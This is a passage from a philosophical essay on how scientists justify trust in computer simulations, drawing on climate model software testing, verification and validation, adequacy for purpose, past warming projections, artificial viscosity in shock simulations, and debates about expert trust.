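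They put the practical limit at about 300 lines, which they say gives roughly 10⁸ paths that would take five to ten years to test. 2³⁰ is actually about 10⁹ paths, which would take 34 years at one test per second, but removing a few branches would bring the numbers close to theirs.

Symons and Horner also consider some ways around this problem. One could write a program to do the testing, but someone would have to test that program too. One could also use model checking, in which an algorithm checks whether a model has certain logical properties. But someone would still have to show that the software matches the model, and they think this generally takes as long as testing every path. They grant that nobody needs to know how an airbag controller behaves above 300 miles per hour, but argue that its behavior there is unknown without a test.

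The statistical step in Symons and Horner's argument is weak. If a tester picks a program's inputs at random, whether each output is correct is a random variable, however many branches the program has. If 3,000 random inputs all give correct answers, she can be 95 per cent confident that the program fails on fewer than one in a thousand inputs picked the same way. The number of paths doesn't enter the calculation, just as a pollster's margin of error hardly depends on the size of the country. Symons and Horner arrive at impossibly large samples because they want the distribution of errors over all paths, but a user can usually manage with much less information.

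This reply requires two things that climate modellers often lack: a correct answer to compare with each output, and a set of test inputs that resembles the eventual use. A gross error in a path the program follows constantly would probably show up, but a branch that matters only when the Arctic has no summer ice might never run until someone simulates a much warmer world. The path argument is therefore most worrying for conditions far from those in which people have used the program. It is also most worrying for parameterisations, which tend to have many branches and are hard to check with convergence tests.

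Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, accepts the main argument but replies that scientists face similar limits when they evaluate physical systems without software. Nobody has tested a bridge under every possible combination of wind, traffic and temperature, for example.

Symons and Horner give some more direct evidence that scientific software goes wrong. A widely used program for simulating gravity among many bodies, nbody6, has about 30,000 lines, and in about 10,000 places its arithmetic mixes numbers stored with different precision. Removing these mixtures changes the results. They also cite 1997 work by the software researcher Les Hatton, which they describe as showing that about 15 randomly chosen scientific programs from different fields were accurate to one significant digit at most. *Assessing climate model software quality* (Pipitone and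 Easterbrook, 2012) describes a narrower test, in which Hatton gave the same data to nine programs for processing seismic surveys. The programs were all supposed to do the same thing, but their results agreed to only one significant digit. That is still alarming, but it comes from one field.

### Counting defects in climate codes

Horner and Symons (2019), in *Understanding Error Rates in Software Engineering*, say that a program's reliability depends largely on how its errors are distributed and what they do in use. The number of possible paths through the program determines neither. Pipitone and Easterbrook counted the defects that developers had found and fixed in three leading climate codes, two full climate models and an ocean model. They compared the results with those for well-known open-source projects, including the Apache web server and VTK, a package for scientific graphics.

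Pipitone and Easterbrook defined a defect as any problem worth fixing, and they counted defects in two ways. One count used formal reports, or tickets, that developers had marked as fixed. The other used the notes programmers write when they change code, if the note contained a word such as "bug" or "fix" or referred to a ticket. They then divided each count by the size of the program. The table gives median defects per thousand lines of code when they assigned to each version the defects dated within six months of its release.

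| | From programmers' notes | From tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean model | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Climate model 1 | 1.17 | 0.07 |
| Climate model 2 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Apache | 3.59 | 0.76 |
| VTK | 1.22 | 0.01 |

Published figures for respected industrial software are mostly higher, from 0.8 for an air-traffic control system to 30 for ordinary development at IBM. Pipitone and Easterbrook conclude that the climate codes are as good as the comparison projects or better. Their numbers support this for the comparison with Apache, but VTK has a lower ticket-based rate than all three climate codes.

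Developers may find few defects because they don't look for them. For this reason, a 2012 blog post, *Low defect density implies climate code less, not more, reliable*, accepts the numbers but draws the opposite conclusion. Pipitone and Easterbrook largely concede the point. They say an abandoned program could have a very low defect rate, and the comparison is effectively meaningless without knowing how hard each team looked. Their sample may also favour careful centres, since these are more likely to agree to such a study.

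They suggest several explanations for the low rates, some much more reassuring than others. The programmers are experts in the subject and may make fewer mistakes. They may also run only a few of the many possible configurations, leaving mistakes in the rest undiscovered. Some errors make a model crash or produce an absurd climate, so developers fix them before anyone files a report. Others may have little effect, because a climate has many ways of moving energy around. One modeller described the system as "tolerant to the inclusion of bugs". That tolerance would be reassuring for projections of global temperature, but a bug that barely affects today's climate could still matter in a warmer one.

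### How a climate centre tests a change

Another possible explanation is that climate modellers review changes unusually carefully. In *Engineering the Software for Understanding Climate Change*, Easterbrook and Johns (2009) studied the culture and working practices of scientists at the Met Office's Hadley Centre, which developed HadCM3. The scientists wrote and used the code themselves, mostly with little or no training in software engineering. Many people could propose changes, but a few "code owners" controlled each part of the model, and every change had to be reviewed.

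The centre used bit comparison for changes that should not affect the results, such as tidying the code. The programmer runs the old and new versions from the same starting state and checks that the outputs are identical to the last bit. In a chaotic model even a tiny unintended difference will soon spread, so a run of a few simulated days can be a sensitive test. But passing it only shows that the new version behaves like the old one, including any mistakes they share.

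If a change is supposed to alter the results, someone has to decide whether the difference is acceptable. The scientists made standard sets of maps and graphs from each run, which they called validation notes, and used them to compare the new version with earlier runs and to judge whether its climate looked right. Researchers faced a similar problem when they moved HadCM3 from a Cray supercomputer to a cluster of cheaper machines. They compared a century of simulation from the Cray with five centuries from the cluster.

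Comparisons like these can miss small errors. Pipitone and Easterbrook discuss what the software researcher Daniel Hook calls the tolerance problem: modellers who already expect some error from the grid and the parameterisations cannot detect a programming mistake whose effect is smaller than that error. A bug that added a centimetre to HadCM3's 44 centimetres of sea-level rise could easily go unnoticed.

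## Checking a simulation against observations (validation)

A program can solve its equations perfectly and still be wrong about the world. The heated rod program, for example, leaves out the heat that a bare rod loses to the air along its sides. Refining the grid would never reveal this omission, so somebody has to heat a rod and compare its measured temperatures with the program's. Such comparisons are the main part of validation. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argue that verification can achieve a high degree of confidence, while validation remains the major bottleneck.

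Even a measurement may not reveal the mistake, because a second error can cancel it. Suppose the rod lies in air at 0 degrees with its ends in ice, and its temperature starts as half a sine wave with 100 degrees in the middle. Conduction cools it at a rate of 8 per cent a minute, and the air adds another 2. The program ignores the air, but its value for α is a quarter too high, so its cooling rate is also 10 per cent. After ten minutes the middle of the rod is at 37 degrees, and the program's predictions are correct along the whole rod. On a rod twice as long, however, conduction cools only a quarter as fast, while the air cools at the same rate as before. After ten minutes the middle of this rod is at 67 degrees, but the program predicts 78.

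The two errors cancelled for one rod but not the other. An engineer could have caught them by measuring α separately on an insulated rod.

### From the parts to the whole

This is one reason engineers test the parts of a simulation before the whole. William Oberkampf and Christopher Roy, who wrote a textbook on verification and validation, describe a hierarchy of tests that starts with single physical processes and builds up through simple combinations and subsystems to the complete system. For a simulated car crash, an engineer might first stretch strips of steel until they tear, then crush a single welded beam, then drive the front end of a car into a wall, and finally crash a whole car. If the program correctly predicts how the strips tear but not how the beam crumples, she has a good idea where to look for the mistake.

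Data become scarcer towards the top of the hierarchy. Strips of steel are cheap, and the engineer can measure almost all the properties that the program needs as input. Each full crash destroys a car, and nobody knows the exact thickness of every panel in it. Some simulations have no data at the top. Nobody will breach a nuclear reactor to check a simulation of how radioactive material would spread, and nobody has observed the climate of 2100. People often use simulations because such data are scarce.

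Accurate parts do not guarantee an accurate simulation. Engineers sometimes set an error limit for each part in advance, such as within 5 per cent of the measurements. But several errors within the limit may add up, and an error above it may be harmless if another part reliably offsets it.

### The argument that validation is impossible

In the 1980s and 1990s, American agencies used computer models to judge whether nuclear waste could be stored safely at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued that this is impossible for any model of a natural system. They took "verify" to mean "show to be true", which is a much stronger requirement than checking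 that a program solves its equations.

Their argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a proof in logic, nothing outside the stated premises can affect the conclusion. Natural systems are open, so factors missing from the premises can change the outcome. Their everyday example is a writer who says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay at home and revise a paper. It rains, but a visitor finds that she is not there and concludes that her statement was false. She had left because her mother had died. Her statement was incomplete, and no one could have listed in advance everything that might interfere with it.

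A model of water flowing through rock is similarly incomplete. It needs a value for how easily water passes through each block of rock. A block may be kilometres across, but geologists usually measure this property on a much smaller scale, and drilling enough holes to supply the missing data would change how the water flows. The observations used to check the model also rest on assumptions. Many geochemical models, for example, assume that the minerals in a rock have reached equilibrium with the water around them, although many rocks show signs that they haven't.

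If such a model disagrees with observations, it may be hard to tell whether the fault lies in the main idea, an input or one of the extra assumptions. If it agrees, a different model might have agreed just as well, or errors may have cancelled, as they did for the first rod. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is a fallacy, the same one the visitor would commit if he found the writer at home and concluded that it must be raining. Oreskes and colleagues accept that agreement can confirm a model to some degree, and that more agreements, and more varied ones, confirm it more strongly.

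The logic is correct, but it applies to all of science. Oreskes and colleagues themselves say that no general claim about nature can be certain, so this is no special reason to distrust simulations. Their evidence from actual models is more worrying. Hydrologists had taken groundwater models that matched past data and compared their forecasts with later events. A review of five such studies found that none of the models had predicted accurately. Typically the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen a change in it, and several had worked from records too short to cover the range of natural conditions. Five is a small sample, but it shows that a model can fit past data well and still predict badly.

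### Adequacy for purpose

According to Rykiel (1996), some ecologists considered validation essential and others considered it impossible. Both groups could be right if those who called it impossible meant proving that a model is true, and those who called it essential meant something more modest. Wendy Parker has developed the modest version in the most detail. In her view, we evaluate a model to find out whether it is adequate for a particular purpose.

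Parker thinks that speaking of confirming a model is usually a mistake. Modellers generally know before any test that their model is false as a description of its target. They know, for example, that the real atmosphere is not made of boxes 100 kilometres wide. People who think that a good fit has confirmed the model in general may also trust results unrelated to that fit. But the claim that a model is adequate for a certain purpose may well be true, and observations can count for or against it.

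By her fairly strict definition, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if people who use it that way, in those circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a model that hurricane forecasters use to predict whether the sea will rise above hazardous levels at certain places on the coast within 48 hours. One correct forecast shows only that the model worked once. Adequacy also depends on the users and their methods. If the forecasters' estimates of the starting conditions tend to contain a certain error and the model amplifies it, the model is inadequate for them, even if it would work well with better data. An unrealistic model can still be adequate. The rod program with its two errors is adequate for anyone who only uses rods of the first length.

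Evaluators can sometimes test adequacy directly, as when a wind farm operator compares a sample of forecasts with the power the turbines produced. For the reactor, scientists can only test the model indirectly, for example on the spread of another substance at another site. If that site is flat and the reactor stands among hills, a good result is weak evidence. Climate projections under different emissions scenarios also need indirect tests, because at most one scenario will happen. Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, adds that evaluators face opaque models and have no settled way to measure a model's quality, so they sometimes cannot reach a confident conclusion.

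Climate scientists seem to judge models by purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a 2022 conference abstract, describes how, when estimating future warming, they gave less weight to some models that simulate unusually fast warming, but did not do so for some other variables.

Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to describing models as adequate. Engineers at Yucca Mountain had said that a model need only be adequate for showing that the site complied with regulations, which leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. This is a fair complaint about the choice of purpose, but stating the purpose lets other people see and dispute it.

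Joel Katzav worries instead that nobody can tell whether climate models are adequate for predicting long-term changes to within a stated margin of error. He suggests asking only whether their results are real possibilities, meaning roughly outcomes that scientists have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve. This saves her account, but it leaves people who rely on the models with less information. A planner learns much less from being told that the sea might rise by 0.44 metres than from being told that it will rise by 0.44 metres, give or take ten centimetres.

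### How much a good fit should count

Parker also proposes judging tests of simulations by a standard she takes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A good result is strong evidence for a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that the result would probably have been bad if the claim were false. An evaluator should therefore ask how the model might fail at its purpose and whether the test would have exposed each failure. Of the two sets of rod measurements, only those of the longer rod were a severe test of whether the program works for rods in general.

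Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 50 per cent chance of being adequate. Suppose she also thinks an adequate model would have a 90 per cent chance of matching the observations, and an inadequate one a 60 per cent chance, perhaps because its errors cancel or because modellers adjusted it to fit. Out of 100 such models, 45 of the 50 adequate ones and 30 of the 50 inadequate ones would match. So 45 of the 75 matching models would be adequate, and a match should raise her confidence from 50 per cent to 60.

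If each inadequate model had only a 0.1 probability of matching, just 5 of them would match. Then 45 of the 50 matching models would be adequate, and her confidence should rise to 90 per cent. The adequate models match equally often in both cases, so she needs some idea of how often inadequate models match before she can tell how much a match should raise her confidence.

Several weak tests can together provide strong evidence for a model if their results are independent. Passing five weak tests could then raise a scientist's confidence in the model from 50 per cent to about 88. But a model that matches global temperatures from 1950 to 2000 will very probably match them from 1960 to 2010 as well, so the second test adds little. This is a good reason to check a climate model against rainfall, sea ice and the effects of volcanic eruptions as well as temperature.

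Mayo considers how often a test would lead to error, rather than assigning probabilities to hypotheses as above. *The Error-Statistical Philosophy* (2021) explains that statisticians calculate this from how the test result would be distributed under different hypothetical values of an unknown quantity. They can do so for the average of a random sample, but nobody has a random sample of inadequate climate models. A figure such as 0.6 can therefore only be an expert's judgement, whether an evaluator follows Mayo or uses the earlier arithmetic.

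That judgement is especially difficult when a model is checked against the past but used to project the future. Writing about climate models in 2017, Christoph Baumberger, Reto Knutti and Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn argue that the usual measures of fit are, by themselves, little help in judging whether a model is adequate for long-term projections. Agreement with other models can help, they say, but modellers should also spell out how far background knowledge supports the model. For example, modellers might have physical reasons to think that the processes that governed past warming will still govern the climate in 2100, and that the model's formulas for them will still hold. Each of these considerations can strengthen the case that a model is adequate, but even together they do not guarantee it. Parker complains that Baumberger and his colleagues say little about how to weigh the considerations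 against each other.

### What happened to past projections of warming

Some climate projections are now old enough to check against what followed. This is a better test than reproducing past temperatures, because the modellers could not have adjusted their models to data that did not yet exist. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared each of 17 projections of global average temperature, made between 1970 and 2001, with five temperature records. Each comparison ran from the projection's year of publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

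Ten of the 17 were consistent. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can fail this test even if the model is good, because its makers also had to guess future emissions. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, points out that a model with perfect physics would still have made a wrong projection if its makers had assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020, as some did. Hausfather and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, of warming per unit of "forcing". Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Suppose a model warmed by 0.6 degrees as its forcing rose by 1.2 units, while the real Earth warmed by 0.5 degrees as its forcing rose by 1. The model projected 20 per cent too much warming, but its warming per unit of forcing was the same as the Earth's.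 On this comparison, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA, which featured in testimony to Congress. The middle of their three scenarios, which they had called perhaps the most plausible, projected about 54 per cent too much warming. Its forcing also grew 27 per cent faster than the best estimate of actual forcing. Correcting for this makes the projection consistent with observations, but the model still warmed about a fifth too much for each unit of forcing (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21).

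It could pass the test anyway because nobody knows exactly how much the real forcing changed, and this uncertainty widens the intervals. The wider intervals probably also explain some of the improvement from 10 to 14. Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The average score was 0.69 both before and after the correction.

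Some of the early successes also depended on errors that cancelled. Several models from the 1970s left out the time it takes to warm the deep ocean, so they warmed too much for a given forcing. They also included only carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. One of them, J. Murray Mitchell's from 1970, scored 0.91 for temperature and only 0.41 for its response to forcing.

The record is still impressive. When modellers made the earliest projections, scientists thought that the world had been cooling for decades, so a model that had the effect of carbon dioxide badly wrong would probably have failed. But the 17 projections are not independent, since five come from two papers by Hansen's group. Many also come from very simple models that contain no weather, so the record supports the claim that scientists understand what drives global temperature over several decades much more than it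 supports any particular complex model. The record also covers only global temperature, and success there does not show that a model can project rainfall in Michigan.

### Using a model for something else

People nevertheless use global climate models for questions of that kind. Winsberg, Morrison and Harvard, in *Climate Models for Guiding Action* (2025), distinguish a model's primary purposes, which its developers build and check it for, from its secondary purposes, which other people use it or its output for. Developers of global models have mostly wanted to estimate global quantities, such as how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles. City planners, water managers and public health agencies want to know what will happen in a particular place, and the models' detailed maps seem to provide that information.

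Much of that detail is what Winsberg and colleagues call "pseudo-detail", meaning small features that modellers distort because it helps the large-scale results. Some models, for instance, have wetlands along coasts that have none, because this makes it easier to join the land and ocean parts of the model. This may not harm an estimate of global warming, but it could seriously mislead someone studying that coast.

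The Great Lakes of North America are a more important case. A climate model may include something that looks like the lakes without computing how they affect the weather around them. To project rain and snow in the region, the model has to simulate how the water circulates, warms and freezes. Winsberg and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found only about a third of the models in one major international comparison included the necessary processes.

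Checking the model against local data does not always reveal the problem. Another study they cite examined runoff into the upper Colorado River. One model's projected change in runoff agreed well with most of the others, but the model had large errors in how runoff responds to rainfall and to temperature, which happened to offset each other. Like the rod program, it could go badly wrong as soon as the errors no longer did so.

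A common remedy is downscaling, in which scientists use a global model's output to produce a more detailed local projection. Some do this with statistical relationships from past weather, but these may not hold in a different climate. Others run a finer regional model inside the global one, but the regional model takes the conditions at its edges from the global model, including any errors.

Winsberg and colleagues conclude that developers have a duty to say which purposes their models are adequate for, and that users share the responsibility. This seems right but may be hard in practice. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good way to evaluate data when the data's producers and users are separate. Her example comes from research on microbes, but climate modellers who release their output to the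 public are in much the same position, because they can't check it for purposes they have never heard of. A port authority that wants a figure for its harbour would have to find out for itself whether the model represents the movement of ice sheets and the shape of the local coast, which most global models largely leave out.

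## Theory, proven techniques and experts as grounds for trust

Someone who simulates the inside of an exploding star can't check most of the result against an exact solution or measurements. Even if she has no doubts about the theory of fluids, she needs a reason to believe the results her program derives from it. Winsberg (1999), in *Sanctioning Models*, argued that philosophers of science had little to offer her because they had mostly asked how scientists justify theories, not how they justify applying them.

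### From theory to a result

In that paper and another from 2001, Winsberg described the reasoning behind a simulation's results as downward, motley and autonomous. It is downward because it starts from accepted theory and moves to a claim about a particular system. It is motley because it also relies on approximations, parameterisations, programming tricks, hardware and laborious calibration. It is autonomous because scientists cannot justify the results entirely by comparing them with observations, which are usually scarce.

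Winsberg explains the last point with a comparison from Wittgenstein. You can learn your posture from a mirror. A portrait might happen to show you in the same posture, but you could tell that it did only if you already knew your posture. A simulation would be like the portrait if scientists could trust it only after measuring everything it computes. They want to use it like a mirror, to learn about the parts of a storm that no weather balloon has reached.

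Because a simulation combines varied ingredients, its result is less secure than the theory behind it. Parker points out that this description suits physics, where modellers start from established equations. It fits some other fields less well. The economist Thomas Schelling had no established theory of neighbourhoods from which to derive the rules of his segregation model. In the model, squares of two colours on a board follow simple preferences about their neighbours, and even mild preferences end in complete separation.

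How much theory matters also depends on what the simulation is for. Nguyen argues in *Using Computer Simulations for Hypothesis-Testing and Prediction* that scientists need well-confirmed theory to explain something with a simulation, but not to predict. Suppose neuroscientists want to know whether the brain holds a telephone number in mind through the continuous firing of certain cells or through temporary changes in the connections between cells. They build a model of each mechanism, using the same assumptions about how neurons work, and see which one better matches recordings of brain activity. If the shared assumptions are false, they learn only which mechanism would be more likely in a brain that worked as assumed. Deep neural networks, by contrast, can predict very accurately with hardly any theory of their subject.

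That is true where people can check the predictions. But Nguyen also discusses a climate model that scientists have tested in several regions and then use to predict temperatures in the Arctic. This works only if the relationships in the model hold there too. Without Arctic data, the best reason to think they do is usually theory, for example that air obeys the same gas law everywhere.

### Artificial viscosity

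Winsberg's main example of a useful falsehood comes from the simulation of shock waves. In a shock, the pressure, density and speed of a gas change abruptly across a thin layer, which for a strong shock in ordinary air is less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Viscosity (friction within the gas) and heat conduction determine this thickness. No practical grid has points close enough together to capture the layer, so modellers often start from the Euler equations, which leave out both effects. The layer then has no thickness, and rules that assume a smooth flow can give badly wrong results there.

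A toy version shows the problem. Take a row of six cells of fluid, where the three on the left move right at speed 1 and the three on the right are at rest. In Burgers' equation, a simple stand-in for the equations of gas flow, the shock between them should travel at speed ½. A crude way to put this equation on a grid is

new u = u − ¼ × (R − L)

where u is the speed in a cell, and L and R are half the squares of the speeds in its left and right neighbours. With this choice of time step, the shock should cross half of cell 4 in two steps, which would give that cell an average speed of 0.5.

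| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact averages after two steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Grid rule after two steps | 1 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Grid rule with a false term | 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0 |

The plain rule gives cell 3 a speed of 1.25, although no fluid started out faster than 1. After a third step it reaches 1.35. The last row shows what happens if the programmer adds another term to the rule:

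¼ × (left neighbour − 2u + right neighbour)

This is the earlier rule for heat in a rod, applied to speed. Faster cells now drag their slower neighbours along, as in a viscous fluid. The impossible speeds disappear, but the shock spreads over about three cells.

The added term, called artificial viscosity, describes the fluid very inaccurately. With cells one metre wide and gas moving at 500 metres per second, it amounts to a viscosity more than ten million times that of air. John von Neumann and Robert Richtmyer introduced the first method of this kind. According to Winsberg, they increased the viscosity and heat conduction in their equations until the shock was thick enough to cover a few cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Winsberg calls artificial viscosity a fiction, meaning a false component that modellers include to help the model as a whole get things right.

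The false term does little harm because it only passes speed from one cell to the next. It cannot change the sum of the speeds, which is 3.5 in each of the last three rows of the table, and that sum determines how far the shock has travelled. Something similar holds in a real gas. The conservation of mass, momentum and energy determines how a shock's speed is related to the jump in pressure across it, whatever the viscosity. Viscosity affects how thick the shock is.

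A modeller can therefore use artificial viscosity to find out where a shock goes and how it changes the gas behind it, over distances of many cells, but not to study the inside of the shock. She must also keep it weak wherever real viscosity matters, such as in the thin layer of air that drags on an aircraft's wing.

Winsberg stresses that the theory of fluids neither specifies what modellers should do when their grid is too coarse to resolve a shock nor certifies the method they settle on. He is right about the choice of method. But the argument from conservation is itself a piece of theory, and it gives a better reason to accept the false term than trial and error alone could.

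### How a technique earns a record

Many modelling techniques lack such a neat argument, and modellers accept them largely because they have worked before. Winsberg compares these techniques to laboratory instruments, following the philosopher Ian Hacking, who wrote that experiments "have a life of their own". Hacking meant partly that experimental results can remain stable while the theories around them change.

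On this account, a technique gains credibility each time its results fit accepted data, calculations on paper or physical intuition, or lead to a correct prediction or a successful piece of engineering. Both the theory and the technique's record then support the next model that uses it. Hacking calls such techniques "self-vindicating", but Winsberg prefers to say they "carry their own credentials".

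In 2003, Winsberg considered the Piecewise Parabolic Method the state of the art for simulating shocks. Most earlier methods assumed that the flow was smooth. This one allows the flow to jump between cells, and uses separate knowledge of how strong waves interact to calculate what happens at each jump. Researchers had used versions of it to simulate laboratory shocks, supernovae, convection in red giant stars and the development of the universe. In Winsberg's view, each successful application and revision gave them more reason to trust it.

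The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that words like "self-vindicating" may suggest that a technique earns trust simply by being used. The worry is reasonable, especially since one of Winsberg's signs of success is agreement with physical intuition. If astrophysicists expect jets to look a certain way and adjust a program until the simulated jets look that way, the agreement is poor evidence for the program's methods. A correct prediction of a laboratory shock is much better evidence.

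A record of successes is hard to judge without knowing the failures. Twenty successes would be impressive in twenty attempts but not in sixty, and a reader of published papers may not be able to tell how many attempts there were.

### Trusting the people who build simulations

Few users of a simulation can examine the record of every technique in it, so they have to rely on other people. Barberousse and Vorms (2014) defend this reliance in *About the warrants of computer-based empirical knowledge*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that users can trust a simulation's output because a chain of justification connects the output to the mathematics, the methods and the experts who built the simulation.

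Some links in this chain are epistemic entitlements. Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, explains an entitlement as a right to believe something without evidence, as long as there is no good reason to doubt it. For example, a driver with a green light may assume that cars on the other road will stop, even though she knows nothing about their drivers. She loses that right if she sees one of the cars swerving.

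The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled to accept what others tell them, provided they understand it and have no stronger reason not to. Otherwise children could not learn a language and researchers could not build on one another's work. Burge extended the argument to mathematical proofs that rely on computers, such as the 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map, in which a computer checked nearly two thousand cases. If the machine works properly, it passes on the mathematical justification without adding to it, so Burge's followers call it a "transparent conveyer". Beisbart argued in 2017 that people may trust simulations on the assumption that they work, as they trust their senses or the word of others.

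In *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, Symons and Alvarado (2019) reject this argument. They think trust in simulations should come from empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. One of their objections is that simulations are not transparent conveyers. For example, if modellers accept the cloud rule's threshold of 80 per cent because it produces reasonable cloud cover, they are relying on observation as well as mathematics. The output then has a different, and usually weaker, justification than the equations.

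Alvarado's view of simulations as instruments implies that trust in the mathematics does not carry over to the machine. He and Symons hold that trust in the machine's makers does not carry over either. We trust a person to do sums because she has shown that she can do them, not just because arithmetic is reliable. A new program must likewise be shown to work, even if its programmers are excellent and its equations are correct. Large simulations often contain new parts, or old parts in new combinations, which gives us a standing reason to doubt them, and an entitlement to trust something lapses when there is such a reason.

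Alvarado adds that scientists do not normally give one another this kind of default trust. At a conference, they assume a speaker is reporting her work honestly, but they still question whether her results are correct. Alvarado may be overstating how careful scientists are, since they also run a great deal of code they have never examined.

Symons and Alvarado seem to have the better argument about the people who build and test simulations. A port authority, by contrast, cannot inspect a climate model's code, and nobody would think it unreasonable for relying on what climate scientists say. But their word is worth relying on only if some of them have evidence that the model works. Entitlement can explain why one person may trust another's word about a model, but whoever first vouches for the model still needs evidence.

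Other philosophers think people should trust the modellers' skill more than any feature of the model. Michael Resch and his colleagues argue that much of the reason to trust simulations is the artistry of the experienced users who interpret them. Symons and Alvarado reply that a philosophy of simulation must explain how a scientist with an opaque program differs from a believer with an oracle. The believer may also admire the skill of the priests who interpret the oracle.

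A scientist's skill is stronger grounds for trust when people can test it. A weather forecaster who dismisses a strange result as a fault in the program may find out the next day that she was wrong, and over many years she can learn which results to dismiss. A modeller who makes the same judgement about the climate of 2100 gets no such correction. Durán and Formanek count expert competence among their indicators of reliability, but the modeller's skill is weaker evidence than the forecaster's. Imbert argues more generally that the reliability of simulation results depends on the practices scientists adopt at each stage of the work, including social practices. This suggests asking who reviewed the code and whether anyone had a reason to look for mistakes, as well as how eminent its programmers are.

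### New combinations and new conditions

Techniques with excellent records can fail when combined. Suppose the fluid at rest in the toy example is explosive, and the shock both accelerates and heats it, so that any cell above a tenth of the full speed is hot enough to explode. After two steps the shock is still halfway through cell 4, but the false term has already given cell 5 a speed of 0.11, so the program sets off the explosion there too early. The heat from cell 5 may then ignite cell 6, and so on, until the explosion spreads at a speed that depends on the grid instead of the chemistry. Artificial viscosity works well for gases that do not burn, and the formula for burning might work well on a fine enough grid, but the modeller could not have foreseen this failure from either record.

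The number of possible interactions in a model grows quickly with the number of parts. A model with 20 parts has 190 pairs. If each pair had an independent 1 in 200 chance of interacting badly, there would be about a 61 per cent chance that at least one pair did, even if every part worked perfectly by itself. Real parts are not independent, and many pairs barely affect each other. Still, the calculation shows why modellers need to test the whole model as well as its parts.

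New conditions are a problem for the same reason, but theory can sometimes show that a method's record of success still applies. The Euler equations have no built-in length scale, so a flow a few centimetres across and another a million kilometres across can be the same flow at different scales, if the gases behave alike and the ratios of speeds and densities match. This is a good reason to count a method's success with laboratory shocks in favour of its treatment of shocks in stars. This argument does not cover gravity, nuclear burning or radiation, which matter in a supernova but hardly at all in the laboratory.

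The grounds for trusting a climate model also differ from part to part. Weather forecasters test rules for the movement of air every day, and air in a warmer world will still move according to the same laws. A cloud rule may have an equally long record, but only in roughly today's climate, and no law fixes the threshold at 80 per cent. If the right threshold changes as the world warms, decades of producing realistic clouds would be a poor reason to trust the rule's contribution to HadCM3's 0.44 metres.

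## Whether simulation raised new problems for philosophy of science

By the early 2000s, several philosophers had claimed that simulation raises problems of justification that ordinary modelling does not, and that it needs its own epistemology, or theory of knowledge. In 2009, Frigg and Reiss replied in *The Philosophy of Simulation: Hot New Issues or Same Old Stew?* that such claims were overblown and that the problems were mostly old ones. Many worries about simulations apply equally to other models. For example, a rule for representing clouds that may stop working in a warmer world would be just as doubtful in a model solved with pencil and paper.

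### The argument that nothing is new

Frigg and Reiss start from the premise that before relying on a simulation's result, somebody would have to know whether the model fits its target (validation) and whether the computer has solved the model's equations well enough (verification).

They argue that validation is an old problem. The liquid drop model in physics treats an atomic nucleus as a drop of fluid. Physicists can work it out on paper, but they still have to ask how far a nucleus behaves like a drop. Paper models also contain idealisations and fudge factors, and modellers rarely deduce them from theory alone. So Winsberg's description of simulation as downward, motley and autonomous fits a good deal of science that involves no computer. (Winsberg's answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that simulation is new in having all these features at once.)

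They say that verification is a mathematical problem. How accurate a computation must be may depend on what the result is for, but once someone has set the standard, checking the computation against it is purely mathematical. Pure mathematicians also use computers, for example to study fractals, without ever having to ask whether a model fits the world. This suggests that the question of fit is independent of verification. If simulation raises no other questions, then philosophers already know the problem of fit and can leave verification to mathematicians.

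Frigg and Reiss illustrate the point with a pendulum that has a hinge in its arm. A student can solve the equation of motion on paper when the hinge is locked, but only a computer can calculate the swing once the hinge is free. The symbols in the equation still stand for the same angle, position and momentum, so the harder mathematics hasn't changed how the equation relates to the pendulum.

### Methods that exceed human abilities

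Humphreys replied that a mathematical matter can also be philosophical. Non-Euclidean geometry and Gödel's incompleteness theorems were results in mathematics, and both changed what philosophers thought people could know.

Humphreys's main claim is that computational science moves human beings away from the centre of the pursuit of knowledge. Locke, Berkeley and Hume wrote about specifically human knowledge or understanding, and most later philosophers of science assumed that people do the science and check it. Now machines do some of this work better than anyone could. People therefore have to evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities, which Humphreys calls the "anthropocentric predicament".

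A sceptic can reasonably ask to see every step of a derivation on paper, but not every step of a run of the climate model HadCM3. Anyone who relies on the model therefore has to say what kind of evidence can replace following the computation.

Humphreys also thinks the hinged pendulum supports his side. If a mathematician found an exact formula for its motion, people could see how the prediction follows from the equation, and the opacity would disappear. The justification would be quite different, even though the symbols would mean what they always did.

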